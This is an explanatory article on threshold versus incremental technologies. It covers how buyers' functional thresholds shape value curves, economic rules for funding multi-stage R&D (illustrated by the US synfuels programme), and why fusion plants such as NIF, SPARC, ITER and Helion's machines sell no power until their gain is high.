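# Threshold technologies and technologies that pay off incrementally

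## What is the difference between a threshold technology and an incremental one?

A threshold technology is worth little or nothing to buyers until its performance passes a definite level. An incremental technology has some buyers at each stage of its improvement. Fusion power plants, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei as the sun does, are the usual example of a threshold technology, because an electricity company has no use for a plant that consumes more power than it delivers. Quantum computers, which must correct their own errors before they can run long calculations, are another. Computer chips and solar panels are the standard incremental examples, since their makers sold weak, expensive early versions and put some of the proceeds into better ones.

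The difference affects who pays for development. The maker of an incremental product can fund part of next year's research from this year's sales, but a company working towards a threshold needs money from governments, donors or investors until its product reaches it. The difference also affects forecasts, because sales are one of the few signs of progress that outsiders can check.

### The value curve

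Both definitions describe the shape of a curve that plots how much all buyers together would pay for a product in a year against the product's performance, as a percentage of some target. The curve for a threshold technology stays flat near zero and then jumps, while the curve for an incremental technology rises from near the start. The table gives invented values for two technologies that are worth the same once they reach the target.

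| Performance, as a share of the target | Yearly sales, threshold technology | Yearly sales, incremental technology |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0 | $5 million |
| 50% | $0 | $20 million |
| 75% | $0 | $50 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $100 million |

At the 75 percent mark, the maker of the incremental product sells $50 million a year, and the last quarter of the improvement is worth another $50 million. The maker of the threshold product has sold nothing, and the whole $100 million depends on the last quarter. An outsider who looked only at sales could not tell whether the threshold project was at 25 percent or 75 percent. These percentages measure performance, not time or effort, so the last quarter might take a year or half a century.

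In *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, the management scholars Adner and Levinthal (2001) offer an explanation, based on differences among buyers, for why one curve jumps and another climbs. In their computer model of a market, each buyer has a functional threshold, the lowest performance at which that buyer will pay for the product at all. Below that threshold, the buyer considers the product "junk" and won't buy it at any price. Their example is a machinist who drills high-precision parts and cannot use a drill press with loose tolerances even if it is nearly free. Each buyer also has a maximum price for a product that only just meets the threshold.

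Past the threshold, buyers will pay more for better performance, but at a diminishing rate. Suppose a buyer will pay at most P₀ for a product that just meets their threshold, F₀. In the runs that Adner and Levinthal present, that buyer will pay at most P₀ × (F − F₀ + 1)^0.25 for a product of performance F, so a product 15 units above the threshold is worth only twice as much to them as one that just meets it. Any single buyer therefore gets most of the value in one jump at the threshold, even from an ordinary product.

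The smooth curve of an incremental technology is the sum of many buyers' jumps, which occur at different levels of performance. Adner and Levinthal gave their model a hundred buyers, with functional thresholds spread evenly between 1 and 20, and started a crude new product at a performance of 2. Each improvement raised the product's performance by 1, enough to meet the requirements of about five more buyers. Whether those five bought it then depended on the price. Firms in the model chose whatever promised the most profit in the next period alone, and that was enough to keep them improving the product.

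Suppose instead that all hundred buyers had a threshold of 20. Under the same rules, a firm starting at 2 would not profit from any of the first seventeen improvements, so it would have no reason to begin. Real companies and governments look further ahead, which is why fusion laboratories exist, but someone other than the customer has to pay for those seventeen improvements.

Crude products that survive usually do so through a niche market, a small group of buyers who will pay for an early version that most buyers would reject. The early customers for xerography, the process behind the photocopier, were firms that made master plates for offset printing. They could use the machine for that one specialised job, while ordinary offices found it too complex and unreliable. Offices became a market only after much more development.

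Adner and Levinthal's model is a simulation illustrated with examples from business history, and they did not test it statistically against a sample of technologies. They also assumed that performance improves by equal steps and never reaches a technical ceiling. The model can explain why demand changes smoothly or abruptly, but not whether engineers can reach a given level of performance.

### Physical, functional and competitive lines

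When people say that a technology "works", they may mean that it has crossed any one of three lines. It crosses a physical line when the underlying process works at all, a functional line when some buyer will pay for the result, and a competitive line when it beats what buyers already use.

Early cars were well past the physical line, since they moved under their own power. But for most travellers they had not reached the functional line, because a car that breaks down every fifteen miles cannot replace a horse at any price, as Adner and Levinthal remark. Satellite positioning, by contrast, already worked well enough for the government agencies that paid thousands of dollars for a system. The price still had to fall to around $500 before a commercial product became feasible.

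News about fusion usually reports the fusion gain, which is the energy that the reactions release divided by the energy put into the fuel. In *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026) add an economic gain, which compares a plant's income with its costs over its working life. Below an economic gain of 1, they write, "there is no prospect of net returns." Even a plant that reaches 1 may lose money, because their formula leaves out some real costs. The formula includes the price of energy, so where rival power stations set that price, a plant has to compete with them to reach the threshold of 1. A reactor could have an excellent fusion gain and still have an economic gain below 1, for instance because its inner surfaces wear out quickly and the plant earns nothing while engineers replace them.

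The American defence research agency DARPA makes a similar distinction for quantum computers. *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (DARPA, 2026) describes a programme to determine whether any design can reach "utility-scale operation" by 2033. DARPA defines this as the point where the value of the machine's computations exceeds its cost. A laboratory may show that error correction works long before then, but that physical result would not prove that the machine is worth buying.

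Functional and competitive thresholds can also move while engineers work towards them. New software keeps raising the minimum performance that a personal computer needs. In 1997 the threshold fell for many people because the internet gave them a use for a computer that required less power than earlier uses, and machines under $1,000 suddenly found buyers. Regulators move thresholds too. When Adner and Levinthal wrote, California required cleaner generating stations than North Dakota did, so the same generator could be acceptable in one state and worthless in the other.

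### Why one technology can carry both labels

Whether a technology is threshold or incremental therefore depends on the goal, the buyer and the rival product, as well as on the technology itself.

How much a buyer gains from a new product depends on what the buyer already has. A firm that owns a substitute will pay only for the improvement over it, while a similar firm without one will pay for the whole benefit. A product half as good as the substitute may therefore be worth nothing to the first firm and a great deal to the second.

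Fusion shows how much the buyer and the goal matter. The reactions release neutrons as well as energy, and some customers want the neutrons. Wesoff, in *A fusion firm that's already making money*, reports on SHINE Technologies, a Wisconsin company that uses fusion neutrons for industrial imaging and materials testing. Its chief executive, Greg Piefer, says a kilowatt-hour of fusion energy sells for perhaps 5 cents, while the neutrons can bring as much as $100,000 per kilowatt-hour in some markets. Piefer expected revenue of about $50 million from this business in 2025. The machine consumes far more energy than it releases, but that doesn't matter to these buyers.

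SHINE plans to sell fusion first to the buyers who pay the most per unit, then to those who pay progressively less. Atomic Insights' *Atomic Show #346* gives the company's figures per kilowatt-hour of fusion output: about $100,000 for testing, about $100 for making medical isotopes (radioactive materials for scans and treatment), about $1 for recycling spent nuclear fuel, and 10 to 20 cents for electricity. An investor in SHINE sponsors the site, and the lower prices are the company's targets. Still, the plan is a good example of an incremental path for a technology that most people consider a threshold one.

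Parisi, Schwartz and colleagues (2025), in *Isotope Production in Fusion Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by calculation. They estimate that a 3-megawatt fusion machine with a gain far below 1 could meet world demand for molybdenum-99, a medical isotope. They also find that a power plant that also turned mercury into gold could cover its costs at a gain of roughly 3 to 5, while one selling only electricity would need 10 to 100. Most of these researchers work for a fusion company, Marathon Fusion, and no one has built such a plant. But even if their exact numbers are wrong, the gain a machine needs still depends on what its owner sells.

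It is harder to say how much closer the neutron business brings fusion electricity. Piefer argues that selling neutrons lets SHINE practise fusion and make it cheaper, but he also told Wesoff that the company does not yet know which approach it would use for energy, and that its own is no more likely to win than anyone else's. SHINE still needs outside funding despite its sales. It had raised nearly $800 million by the time of Wesoff's article, and *Janesville isotope plant gets $263 million in finalized federal financing* (The Madison Focal, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy finalised a loan in October 2026 to help it complete its isotope plant. Fusion is therefore incremental for people who buy neutrons but remains a threshold technology for an electricity company, and neutron sales may or may not fund the move from one market to the other.

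A sudden rise in sales can also mislead. Adner and Levinthal argue in *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies* that apparent revolutions such as wireless communication and the internet came from moving an existing line of technology into a new use, where more people wanted it, rather than from an isolated technical breakthrough. On that view, sales may jump because a product has found new buyers, without a comparable jump in what it can do.

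### Feedback loops, receding timelines and reference classes

A commercial feedback loop is the cycle in which a better product brings in revenue and investment, which pay for further improvement. Piefer describes SHINE's plan this way, with semiconductor makers as the model. The company would start with a small market that pays right away, reinvest part of the income, and move on to bigger markets. The loop works only where the value curve rises. Where the curve is flat, a better product brings in no more revenue than a worse one, and any funding comes from people betting that the technology will reach the far end of the curve.

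A receding timeline is a forecast arrival date that moves later as time passes, so that the goal stays about as far off. Fusion is often joked about in these terms. Wesoff calls it an energy source that has been 40 years from commercialisation for 50 years, and World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) describes it as always 20 years away. An ordinary delay only postpones the arrival. A project that is ten years off will still arrive after twenty years if its date slips by six months every year, but it will never arrive if the date slips by a full year every year.

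A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge how a new case is likely to turn out. To estimate the chance that a particular flight will crash, a forecaster can look at the record of all aircraft, of that model, or of that airline over the past ten years. The method is a useful check on planners, who tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But every case belongs to many classes, which produce different estimates, and arithmetic can't determine which class to use.

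That weakness is central to a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to remain the same few years away, as fusion has. *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It argues that physicists know the laws that govern fusion and can work out what a reactor requires, whereas AGI has no equivalent theory. An obvious reply is that AI companies already have paying customers on a very large scale, while no fusion company sells power. Is that revenue a good reason to stop classing AGI with technologies whose predicted dates keep receding? Or is AGI a separate threshold, which today's AI products fall short of in roughly the way that neutron sales fall short of fusion electricity?

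## What happens to funding and schedules when a technology pays only at the end?

Funders have to pay for a threshold technology for years before it earns anything, without knowing whether it ever will. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) works out when a rational funder should keep paying. Its rule supports some projects that the usual comparison of total costs with total benefits would reject, because a funder who can stop later risks less by starting now.

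### When to pay for the next stage

Suppose a new kind of power plant needs a $10 million experiment and then $80 million of construction. The experiment has a one-in-four chance of showing that the finished plant would be worth $160 million. Otherwise it will show that the plant would be worthless. A funder who had to commit to the whole project at the start would spend $90 million for an average payoff of $40 million. A funder who can stop after the experiment spends $10 million for a one-in-four chance of making $80 million on construction. That chance is worth $20 million on average, so the experiment is worth funding even though it will probably show that the plant should not be built.

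Roberts and Weitzman's model extends this reasoning to a project with many stages. The stages come in a fixed order, each costs money, and the payoff arrives only after the last. At every point the funder reviews the latest estimates and either continues or stops for good. Three assumptions make the mathematics manageable. The funder's estimate of the final payoff follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The uncertainty in that estimate is proportional to the expected remaining cost, so a project with half its expected cost left has half its uncertainty left. The stages are so small that the funder is in effect reviewing the project continuously.

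Let C be the expected cost of finishing the project from here, μ the expected payoff on completion, and σ the standard deviation of that payoff, which measures how uncertain it is. The funder should continue if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a random quantity that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over all the cases in which Y is at least μ. It rises with both μ and σ, so a better or a more uncertain prospect justifies a higher remaining cost. There is no simple intuition for the exact formula. Roberts and Weitzman admit that "the real justification for the theorem is its proof."

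The table applies the formula to a project that needs another $100 million.

| Uncertainty about the payoff (σ) | Lowest expected payoff that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million |
| $50 million | $79 million |
| $100 million | $30 million |
| $125 million | about $0 |
| $200 million | −$104 million |

With no uncertainty, the funder should continue only if the payoff covers the remaining cost. Once the uncertainty, σ, exceeds about 1.25 times that cost, the funder should continue even if the expected payoff is below zero, which means the finished technology would probably be worse than what people already use. The funder would never collect a negative payoff, because they would stop before the end if the payoff still looked negative.

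For example, a project might have $100 million still to spend, an expected payoff of $60 million and an uncertainty of $100 million. Its expected payoff is $40 million less than the remaining cost, but under the model the option to pursue it is still worth about $4 million. The funder has only about a 28 percent chance of completing it. A long record of abandoned projects therefore doesn't prove that the funders were foolish.

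Good prospects are a reason to keep spending on a threshold technology, which pays only when the work is finished, but they can be a reason to stop research if the owner can collect the payoff without finishing it. For example, if a company could launch a product today, more market research is worth paying for only while the decision to launch is close. If the product's prospects are already good, the company does better to start selling it.

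How strict the funder should be also depends on when the uncertainty goes away. If cheap early tests remove most of it, as wind-tunnel tests on small models do for a new aircraft, the funder can be lenient at first and strict later. If most of it remains until late, the funder should be strict at the start of a long project. Roberts and Weitzman point out that anyone who can choose the order of the stages should begin with those that reveal the most per dollar. The developers of a threshold technology may not have that choice if they can learn what its power will cost only by building a full-size plant. The model also leaves out sudden breakthroughs, since it assumes that a little work changes the estimates only a little.

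Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates uncertainty about how difficult a project is, which only doing the work can resolve, from uncertainty about the price of labour and materials, which resolves over time whether or not anyone is building. Uncertainty about whether fusion can work at all is therefore a reason to run experiments, while uncertainty about next year's steel price is a reason to hold off. Suppose a project that pays $3.20 costs $3 now and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. Starting now earns 20 cents, but waiting and building only if the cost falls earns 60 cents on average.

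The rule also depends on honest estimates. *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, a companion article by Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, requires an expected value to be a true average, which should not tend to drift in one direction as news comes in. A receding timeline breaks that requirement. Suppose a laboratory reports every year that it needs another $100 million, with the same expected payoff of $60 million and the same uncertainty of $100 million. Money already spent does not count, so under the rule the funder should pay every year. To avoid this, the funder has to compare the laboratory's past estimates with what happened, as well as judge the latest one.

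### Synthetic fuel from coal

In the companion article, Weitzman and colleagues used the rule to consider whether the US government should begin a programme of up to $10 billion to find out what it would cost to make liquid fuel from coal. The money would pay for three to five full-size plants, each using a different process. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, many American politicians wanted a crash programme to build an industry that would produce one or two million barrels of the fuel a day by 1990, but Weitzman and colleagues thought this was the wrong proposal to debate.

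Their best estimate of the cost of coal fuel, in 1980 dollars, was $44 a barrel. They started with an engineering estimate of $34 and added $10 because such estimates usually turn out too low. Oil cost $30, so coal fuel was $14 a barrel too expensive. They assumed that the programme would reduce the standard deviation of the cost estimate by $10, and that success would lead to an industry producing a million barrels a day ten years later.

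With those numbers, the cutoff under the rule was $11 a barrel, so the government should start the programme if it expected coal fuel to cost up to that much more than oil in 1990. Nobody would want to build the industry at that price, so the only reason to spend the money was the chance that the plants would turn out much cheaper than expected.

The $14 gap was above the cutoff, so the government should not begin if the gap stayed the same. But if half the cost of coal fuel rose in step with oil prices and the other half stayed fixed, real oil prices had to grow by only 3.2 percent a year to justify a start. Weitzman and colleagues found such growth plausible and recommended going ahead. They also recommended dropping the programme if the results were bad, or if expectations simply failed to improve for some time.

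For more than 25 years, estimates of the cost of synthetic fuel stayed "just above" the price of oil, and even jumped when oil did. The oil price at which synthetic fuel would become profitable therefore kept rising.

Other economists doubted the case for subsidy. Joskow and Pindyck, in *Synthetic Fuels*, asked why private companies were not already preparing to make these fuels if they would be profitable within a decade. Weitzman and colleagues answered that the first company to build a plant would pay for knowledge that its competitors could then use. That could well explain why no company went first, but companies would also hold back from a fuel that was never going to be profitable, so we can't tell from their inaction which explanation is right.

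The programme Congress created in 1980 had little in common with the cautious one in the article. Hans Landsberg, in Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*, describes a Synthetic Fuels Corporation with an allotment of $88 billion and a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, when nobody had built even one plant that could produce 50,000. Landsberg thought learning should have been the main goal. Oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, and companies pulled out. The law had promised that the corporation would last until at least September 1992, but President Reagan signed a bill to close it in December 1985.

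One large plant in North Dakota did make gas from coal on a commercial scale, but it could not sell the gas at a profit. The price of natural gas had collapsed, so the plant needed lower costs to compete. "It was a technological success but a financial failure," James Hartnett, an energy researcher at the University of Illinois, told the Los Angeles Times in *Persian Gulf Crisis Reopening Debate Over Synthetic Fuel* (1990).

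In practice, funders can stop too early or too late, and some critics thought the government had carried on too long. The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, in a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, wrote that "project after project failed" and that the "dogged continuation" of the research seemed incredible.

### How revenue changes the schedule

Roberts and Weitzman's model covers whether to fund the work, but not how fast it goes. A simple growth model with invented numbers illustrates how revenue affects that speed.

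Suppose a goal needs 100 units of work and external funding pays for 2 units a year. A project with no sales takes 50 years. Now give a second project the same external funding plus a commercial feedback loop, in which every unit of work already done brings in enough revenue to pay for another 0.1 units a year. After t years it has completed

x = 20(e^(0.1t) − 1)

units, and it reaches 100 after 17.9 years. At the start, revenue adds nothing. By the end it pays for 10 units a year, five times as much as the external funders do.

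Underestimating the work also delays the two projects by different amounts. Suppose the goal really needs 200 units. The project without sales slips by 50 years, from 50 to 100. The project with sales slips by only 6.1 years, from 17.9 to 24.0, because after year 17.9 it does more than 12 units of work a year. The second project's planners therefore look far more competent, even though both groups underestimated the work by the same amount.

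Most markets have a limit. If revenue can never pay for more than 5 units a year, the second project reaches 100 units after 19.7 years and 200 after 34.0. This cap hardly changes the time to reach 100 units, but it more than doubles the delay if the project turns out to need 200, to 14.3 years.

Progress often gets harder as it goes on, so suppose each further step in performance doubles the total work required. The table shows how many years each project would then need.

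| Total work needed | No revenue | Revenue grows without limit | Revenue capped at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 50 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| 200 units | 100 | 24.0 | 34.0 |
| 400 units | 200 | 30.4 | 62.5 |
| 800 units | 400 | 37.1 | 119.7 |

Without revenue, each step takes twice as long as the one before. If revenue can grow without limit, the steps take 6.1, 6.5 and 6.7 years, and later ones settle at about 6.9. The pace stays steady because income grows exponentially along with costs. The usual real-world example is the chip industry, which paid for increasingly expensive factories out of growing sales. If revenue is capped, the project slows down after reaching the cap, much as a project without revenue does.

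The uncapped column generously assumes that revenue grows with the work done, but customers pay for performance regardless of how much work it took. Suppose revenue funds 10 units of work a year once the project has done 100 units, and another 5 a year after each further step. The next three steps then take 8.3, 11.8 and 18.2 years. A feedback loop keeps a project on schedule only if customers pay enough for each improvement to cover the rising cost of the next one.

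The model can also produce a true receding timeline. Suppose the goal starts at 100 units of work and moves 2 units further away each year as researchers discover new problems. The project without revenue does 2 units of work a year, so it never gets closer, while the project with unlimited revenue reaches the goal after 20.9 years.

### Three ways missing revenue could push dates back

So far the date has moved only because the job was bigger than expected. But depending on external funding could also cause delays, because funders can withdraw, no customer tests the developers' claims, and promising an early date helps developers win funding.

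Funding cuts do the most obvious damage. If external funding stops after ten years in the growth model, the project without revenue stays at 20 units permanently, while the one with uncapped revenue still reaches 100 after 20.7 years. In 1976, planners of American fusion research explicitly tied the schedule to funding by giving different arrival dates for different budgets.

Even a short break in funding can cause a laboratory to lose trained staff. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) estimates that an interruption in funding made research staff 3 percentage points more likely to drop out of employment in the United States. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that universities could not cover even a brief gap. These figures measure employment, not research results, but a laboratory that has lost trained people will probably not return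 to its old pace as soon as funding resumes.

The lack of a market test takes longer to have an effect. A company that sells a poor product soon finds out, because customers complain or buy something else. Without customers, a team can spend years on an approach that will never work, and its funders may have little to go on except the team's own reports. They discover the mistake late, and the expected completion date then slips by years at once.

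Research on cancer drugs suggests that a trusted intermediate test can partly replace a market as a reason to invest. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compared types and stages of cancer. Drug companies usually have to show that patients live longer, so trials take longest for the patients with the best prospects. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while one for early prostate cancer took 18 years. Across all cancers, the researchers counted nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose disease had spread and just over 6,000 for patients whose disease had not.

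For some cancers, regulators accept a measure that can give results much sooner than survival does. Among those cancers, Budish and colleagues found no tendency for the ones with longer survival times to receive less research. An early measure shortens the wait for sales as well as providing evidence, so this result cannot show how much the evidence alone matters. It does show that investors' reluctance depends on more than the science. DARPA's programme for judging quantum computer designs is an attempt to provide a similar early test in a field with no market to judge them.

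Promoters have an incentive to promise early dates. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) argue in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* that when projects compete for money, their promoters gain by understating costs and overstating benefits. The Sydney Opera House began with a political budget of 7 million Australian dollars, which the state premier publicised to win approval before an election. It opened ten years late and cost 102 million.

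Private investors can also be misled about costs. In 1987 the company behind the Channel Tunnel told them that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Its share price more than tripled before the overruns became known, and the tunnel cost twice the forecast. The tunnel resembles a threshold technology because it could carry no trains until it was complete. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that this kind of misstatement is especially likely in big projects of high strategic importance, which describes fusion well.

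However, people miss dates even when they have nobody to impress. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an experiment in which psychology students gave what they considered realistic estimates of when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. A missed date is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster was being deceitful.

### Or is the problem simply harder than expected?

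A project can have steady funding, honest managers and good tests, and still be late because nobody understood how difficult the work was. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, provide the best evidence that this is common. They analysed 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America, most of them the first of their kind, built by private companies that had their own money at stake and products to sell.

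The companies underestimated costs anyway, and more than half of the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. Merrow and colleagues found that most of the error in the cost estimates was associated with how new the technology was, how complex the plant was and how well its builders had defined the project in advance. They found that inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which managers often blamed, were not the main causes. Planners could have known the three main factors early on, so the companies could have anticipated the difficulty.

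The four explanations predict different things, so the right records could help to separate them.

| Possible cause of a slip | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Funding cuts | The project achieves what it planned per dollar, but receives fewer dollars than it planned for |
| No market test | Independent tests expose claims that funders had accepted, and dates slip less in projects that face such tests early |
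| A reward for early dates | People who need the money forecast earlier dates than equally well-informed people who do not |
| A harder problem | The estimate of the remaining work keeps growing although the money arrives on time, and disinterested experts are wrong too |

In practice, the causes of delay affect one another. A team that promises an early date may win a budget that is too small, and when the money runs out, the shortfall will look like a funding cut. Funders also cut projects because they are late. If a project slips and loses funding in the same year, it may be impossible to tell which caused the other without knowing who decided what, and when.

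Funding cuts unrelated to a project's own progress, such as those that follow an election or a fall in the oil price, are the most useful cases for judging whether cuts cause delays. If projects that lose money this way slip further than similar projects that keep their funding, the cuts probably caused the extra delay. If the fully funded projects slip just as far, more money probably would not have prevented the delay.

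## Why can a fusion plant sell no power until late in its development?

A fusion plant must generate more electricity than it uses before it can sell any. It uses electricity to heat its fuel, and it loses energy whenever it turns electricity into heat or heat back into electricity. It therefore has no power to sell until the reactions release several times as much energy as the heaters supply.

### Temperature, density and confinement time

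Most fusion projects plan to use a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, they produce a helium nucleus, which carries about a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. Both fuel nuclei have a positive charge, so they repel each other and fuse only if they collide at very high speed. The fuel therefore has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons.

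In 1955 the physicist J. D. Lawson worked out how hot and dense the plasma in a useful reactor would have to be, and for how long. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) extends his analysis to modern machines. Temperature matters most, because neither density nor time can make up for a plasma that is too cold. The helium nuclei produced by fusion heat the plasma, while X-rays carry heat away. Both effects grow with the square of the density, so making the plasma denser doesn't change the balance between them. Below about 50 million degrees Celsius, a deuterium-tritium plasma loses more heat as X-rays than the helium nuclei can supply. Designers of magnetic machines aim for roughly 120 to 230 million degrees.

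Density and confinement time can substitute for each other. Confinement time measures how slowly heat leaks out of the plasma. A plasma with half the density can do as well if it holds its heat twice as long. The tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber ringed with magnets, is designed to keep a thin plasma hot for a long time. Laser machines instead crush a fuel pellet to an enormous density, so that much of it can fuse before it flies apart.

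The Lawson criterion is the combination of temperature, density and confinement time at which the helium nuclei produced by fusion alone replace all the heat the plasma loses. A plasma that no longer needs outside heating is said to have ignited. Physicists often multiply the three quantities to get the triple product. At about 160 million degrees, the most favourable temperature on this measure, a deuterium-tritium plasma needs a triple product about six times as high to ignite as to reach a fusion gain, Q, of 1.

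Gain rises steeply between those two points because the helium nuclei do a growing share of the heating. Wurzel and Hsu's formula implies that a Q of 4 takes about 2.7 times the triple product of a Q of 1, and that a Q of 20 takes about 5 times. In plasma performance, a machine with a Q of 1 is therefore closer to a power plant than its gain suggests. But Wurzel and Hsu warn that materials, maintenance and cost matter just as much as gain.

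### The gain a plant needs to power itself

Suppose a plant spends 1 unit of electricity on its heaters, and a fraction h of it reaches the fuel. The reactions then release Q × h units of energy. The plasma also gives back the heat that the heaters put in, so the total heat is h × (Q + 1). If the generators turn a fraction g of this heat into electricity, the plant makes g × h × (Q + 1) units. It needs 1 unit to keep the heaters running, so the lowest possible gain is

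Q = 1/(h × g) − 1.

With heaters that are 50 percent efficient and generators that are 40 percent efficient, this comes to 1/0.2 − 1, or 4.

A real plant must also power other equipment, such as coolant pumps, refrigerators for the magnets and fuel-processing machinery. The table shows a plant with these efficiencies whose heaters use 100 megawatts of electricity. The last column assumes that this other equipment uses another 50 megawatts.

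| Fusion gain (Q) | Heat from fusion (MW) | Electricity made (MW) | Left after heating (MW) | Left after all loads (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | −60 | −110 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 0 | −50 |
| 6.5 | 325 | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 500 | 220 | 120 | 70 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 420 | 320 | 270 |

The other equipment raises the minimum gain from 4 to 6.5. Improving the plasma earns the owner nothing from electricity until the gain passes 6.5, after which each extra point adds 20 megawatts to sell.

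Breaking even on energy would not pay for the building, so a commercial plant needs a wider margin. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that the gain, Q, multiplied by the heating efficiency should be at least 10, which means a Q of about 20 for the plant in the table. Lasers might be only 10 percent efficient, in which case a laser plant would need a Q of 24 just to run its lasers and about 100 to be practical.

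### A scientific success with nothing to sell

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a government laser laboratory in California, became the first to get more energy from a controlled fusion experiment than it delivered to the target. Its lasers delivered about 2.1 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of 1.5. But the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). That is more than 130 times the energy the pellet released as heat.

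*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that the laboratory has since reached a gain of 4.13, in April 2025, and has had eight shots in total with a gain above 1. At a gain of 4.13, a plant with 50 percent efficient heaters could just about run them. But in 2022 the facility's lasers delivered to the target only about 0.5 percent of the electrical energy they used. At that efficiency, the formula gives a minimum Q of about 500.

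A shot at the National Ignition Facility in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules. John Holdren, a physicist and former White House science adviser, calculates in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) that even with optimistic assumptions about the generators, this would make about an eightieth of the electricity the shot consumed. The facility manages at best two shots a day, while a power plant would need about ten a second. Each pellet cost around $10,000 when Holdren last checked, and a plant could afford no more than a few cents per pellet.

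The government built the facility for nuclear weapons research, so none of this makes it a failure. More efficient lasers could also close much of the energy gap. But tripling its gain did not give the laboratory any more electricity to sell. The 2022 result did, however, set off a new flow of private money into fusion companies, according to *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* (Becker, 2025).

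### SPARC and ITER

The next machine to pass a gain of 1 may be SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts. In August, Shankland (2026) wrote for the company in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". Its operators plan to begin with low-power plasmas and raise the power gradually. Phil Snyder, who runs the company's plasma physics, says his team designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so a gain of 1 should not be especially hard to reach.

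The company has an interest in sounding confident, but it also has some evidence for its case. Tokamaks have produced results for decades. The best one so far, the Joint European Torus in England, reached a gain of 0.64 in 1997. Outside physicists worried mainly about whether anyone could build SPARC's powerful superconducting magnets, and the company has now tested 13 of the production magnets for the main ring.

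SPARC would have no electricity to sell even if it succeeded completely. Becker explains that the machine has no blanket, the surrounding layer that would catch neutrons and turn their energy into heat for a turbine. Nobody has ever built a full-scale blanket. Because SPARC is small, it can also run for only about 30 seconds at a time before heat could damage the magnets. Commonwealth plans to generate electricity with a later machine, ARC.

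ITER, a much larger tokamak being built in southern France with backing from 34 countries, will not generate electricity either. It is designed for a gain of 10, but equipment problems have delayed construction, and in May 2025 Becker gave an expected completion date of around 2034. A power plant based on ITER's results could not operate before the 2050s. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, though perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds. TechSpot reports that he told the Financial Times "you cannot sell anything" from such a source.

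Several independent experts expect a long gap between the first net electricity and the first commercial plant. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could make more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. He then expects about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. Holdren would bet against one before 2050. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that a fusion machine typically takes 10 to 15 years from its start to approach its best performance. Many companies' schedules do not allow for this, because they promise power on the grid within about ten years.

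### Helion's changing promises

Helion Energy, a company in Washington State, has promised earlier dates than almost all of its competitors. In late 2021 it said that its seventh prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but that year passed without the demonstration. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power by 2028.

Helion's schedule depends on an unusual design. The machine fires two rings of plasma at each other, and magnets squeeze the merged ring until its nuclei fuse. The plasma then expands against the magnetic field, which drives current back into the capacitors that powered the shot. The company compares this to regenerative braking in an electric car. The machine's fuel, deuterium and helium-3, releases most of its energy in charged particles, which, unlike neutrons, can push on the magnetic field.

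If the system works, it would need far less gain than a steam plant. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* cites Wurzel and Hsu, whose formula allows this. If the plant recovers 95 percent of the energy and its heaters are 90 percent efficient, the minimum Q is 0.17. It rises to 0.59 if the plant recovers 70 percent. Helion can therefore reasonably say that it does not need ignition, but it needs extremely efficient electrical equipment.

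The goal for Polaris has since become easier. Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion now talks of "demonstrating electricity from fusion" instead of net electricity. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression*, a research paper on Helion's machines, already used the new wording in January 2025. Helion says it changed the wording because the industry had not defined "net electricity" well and the term caused confusion.

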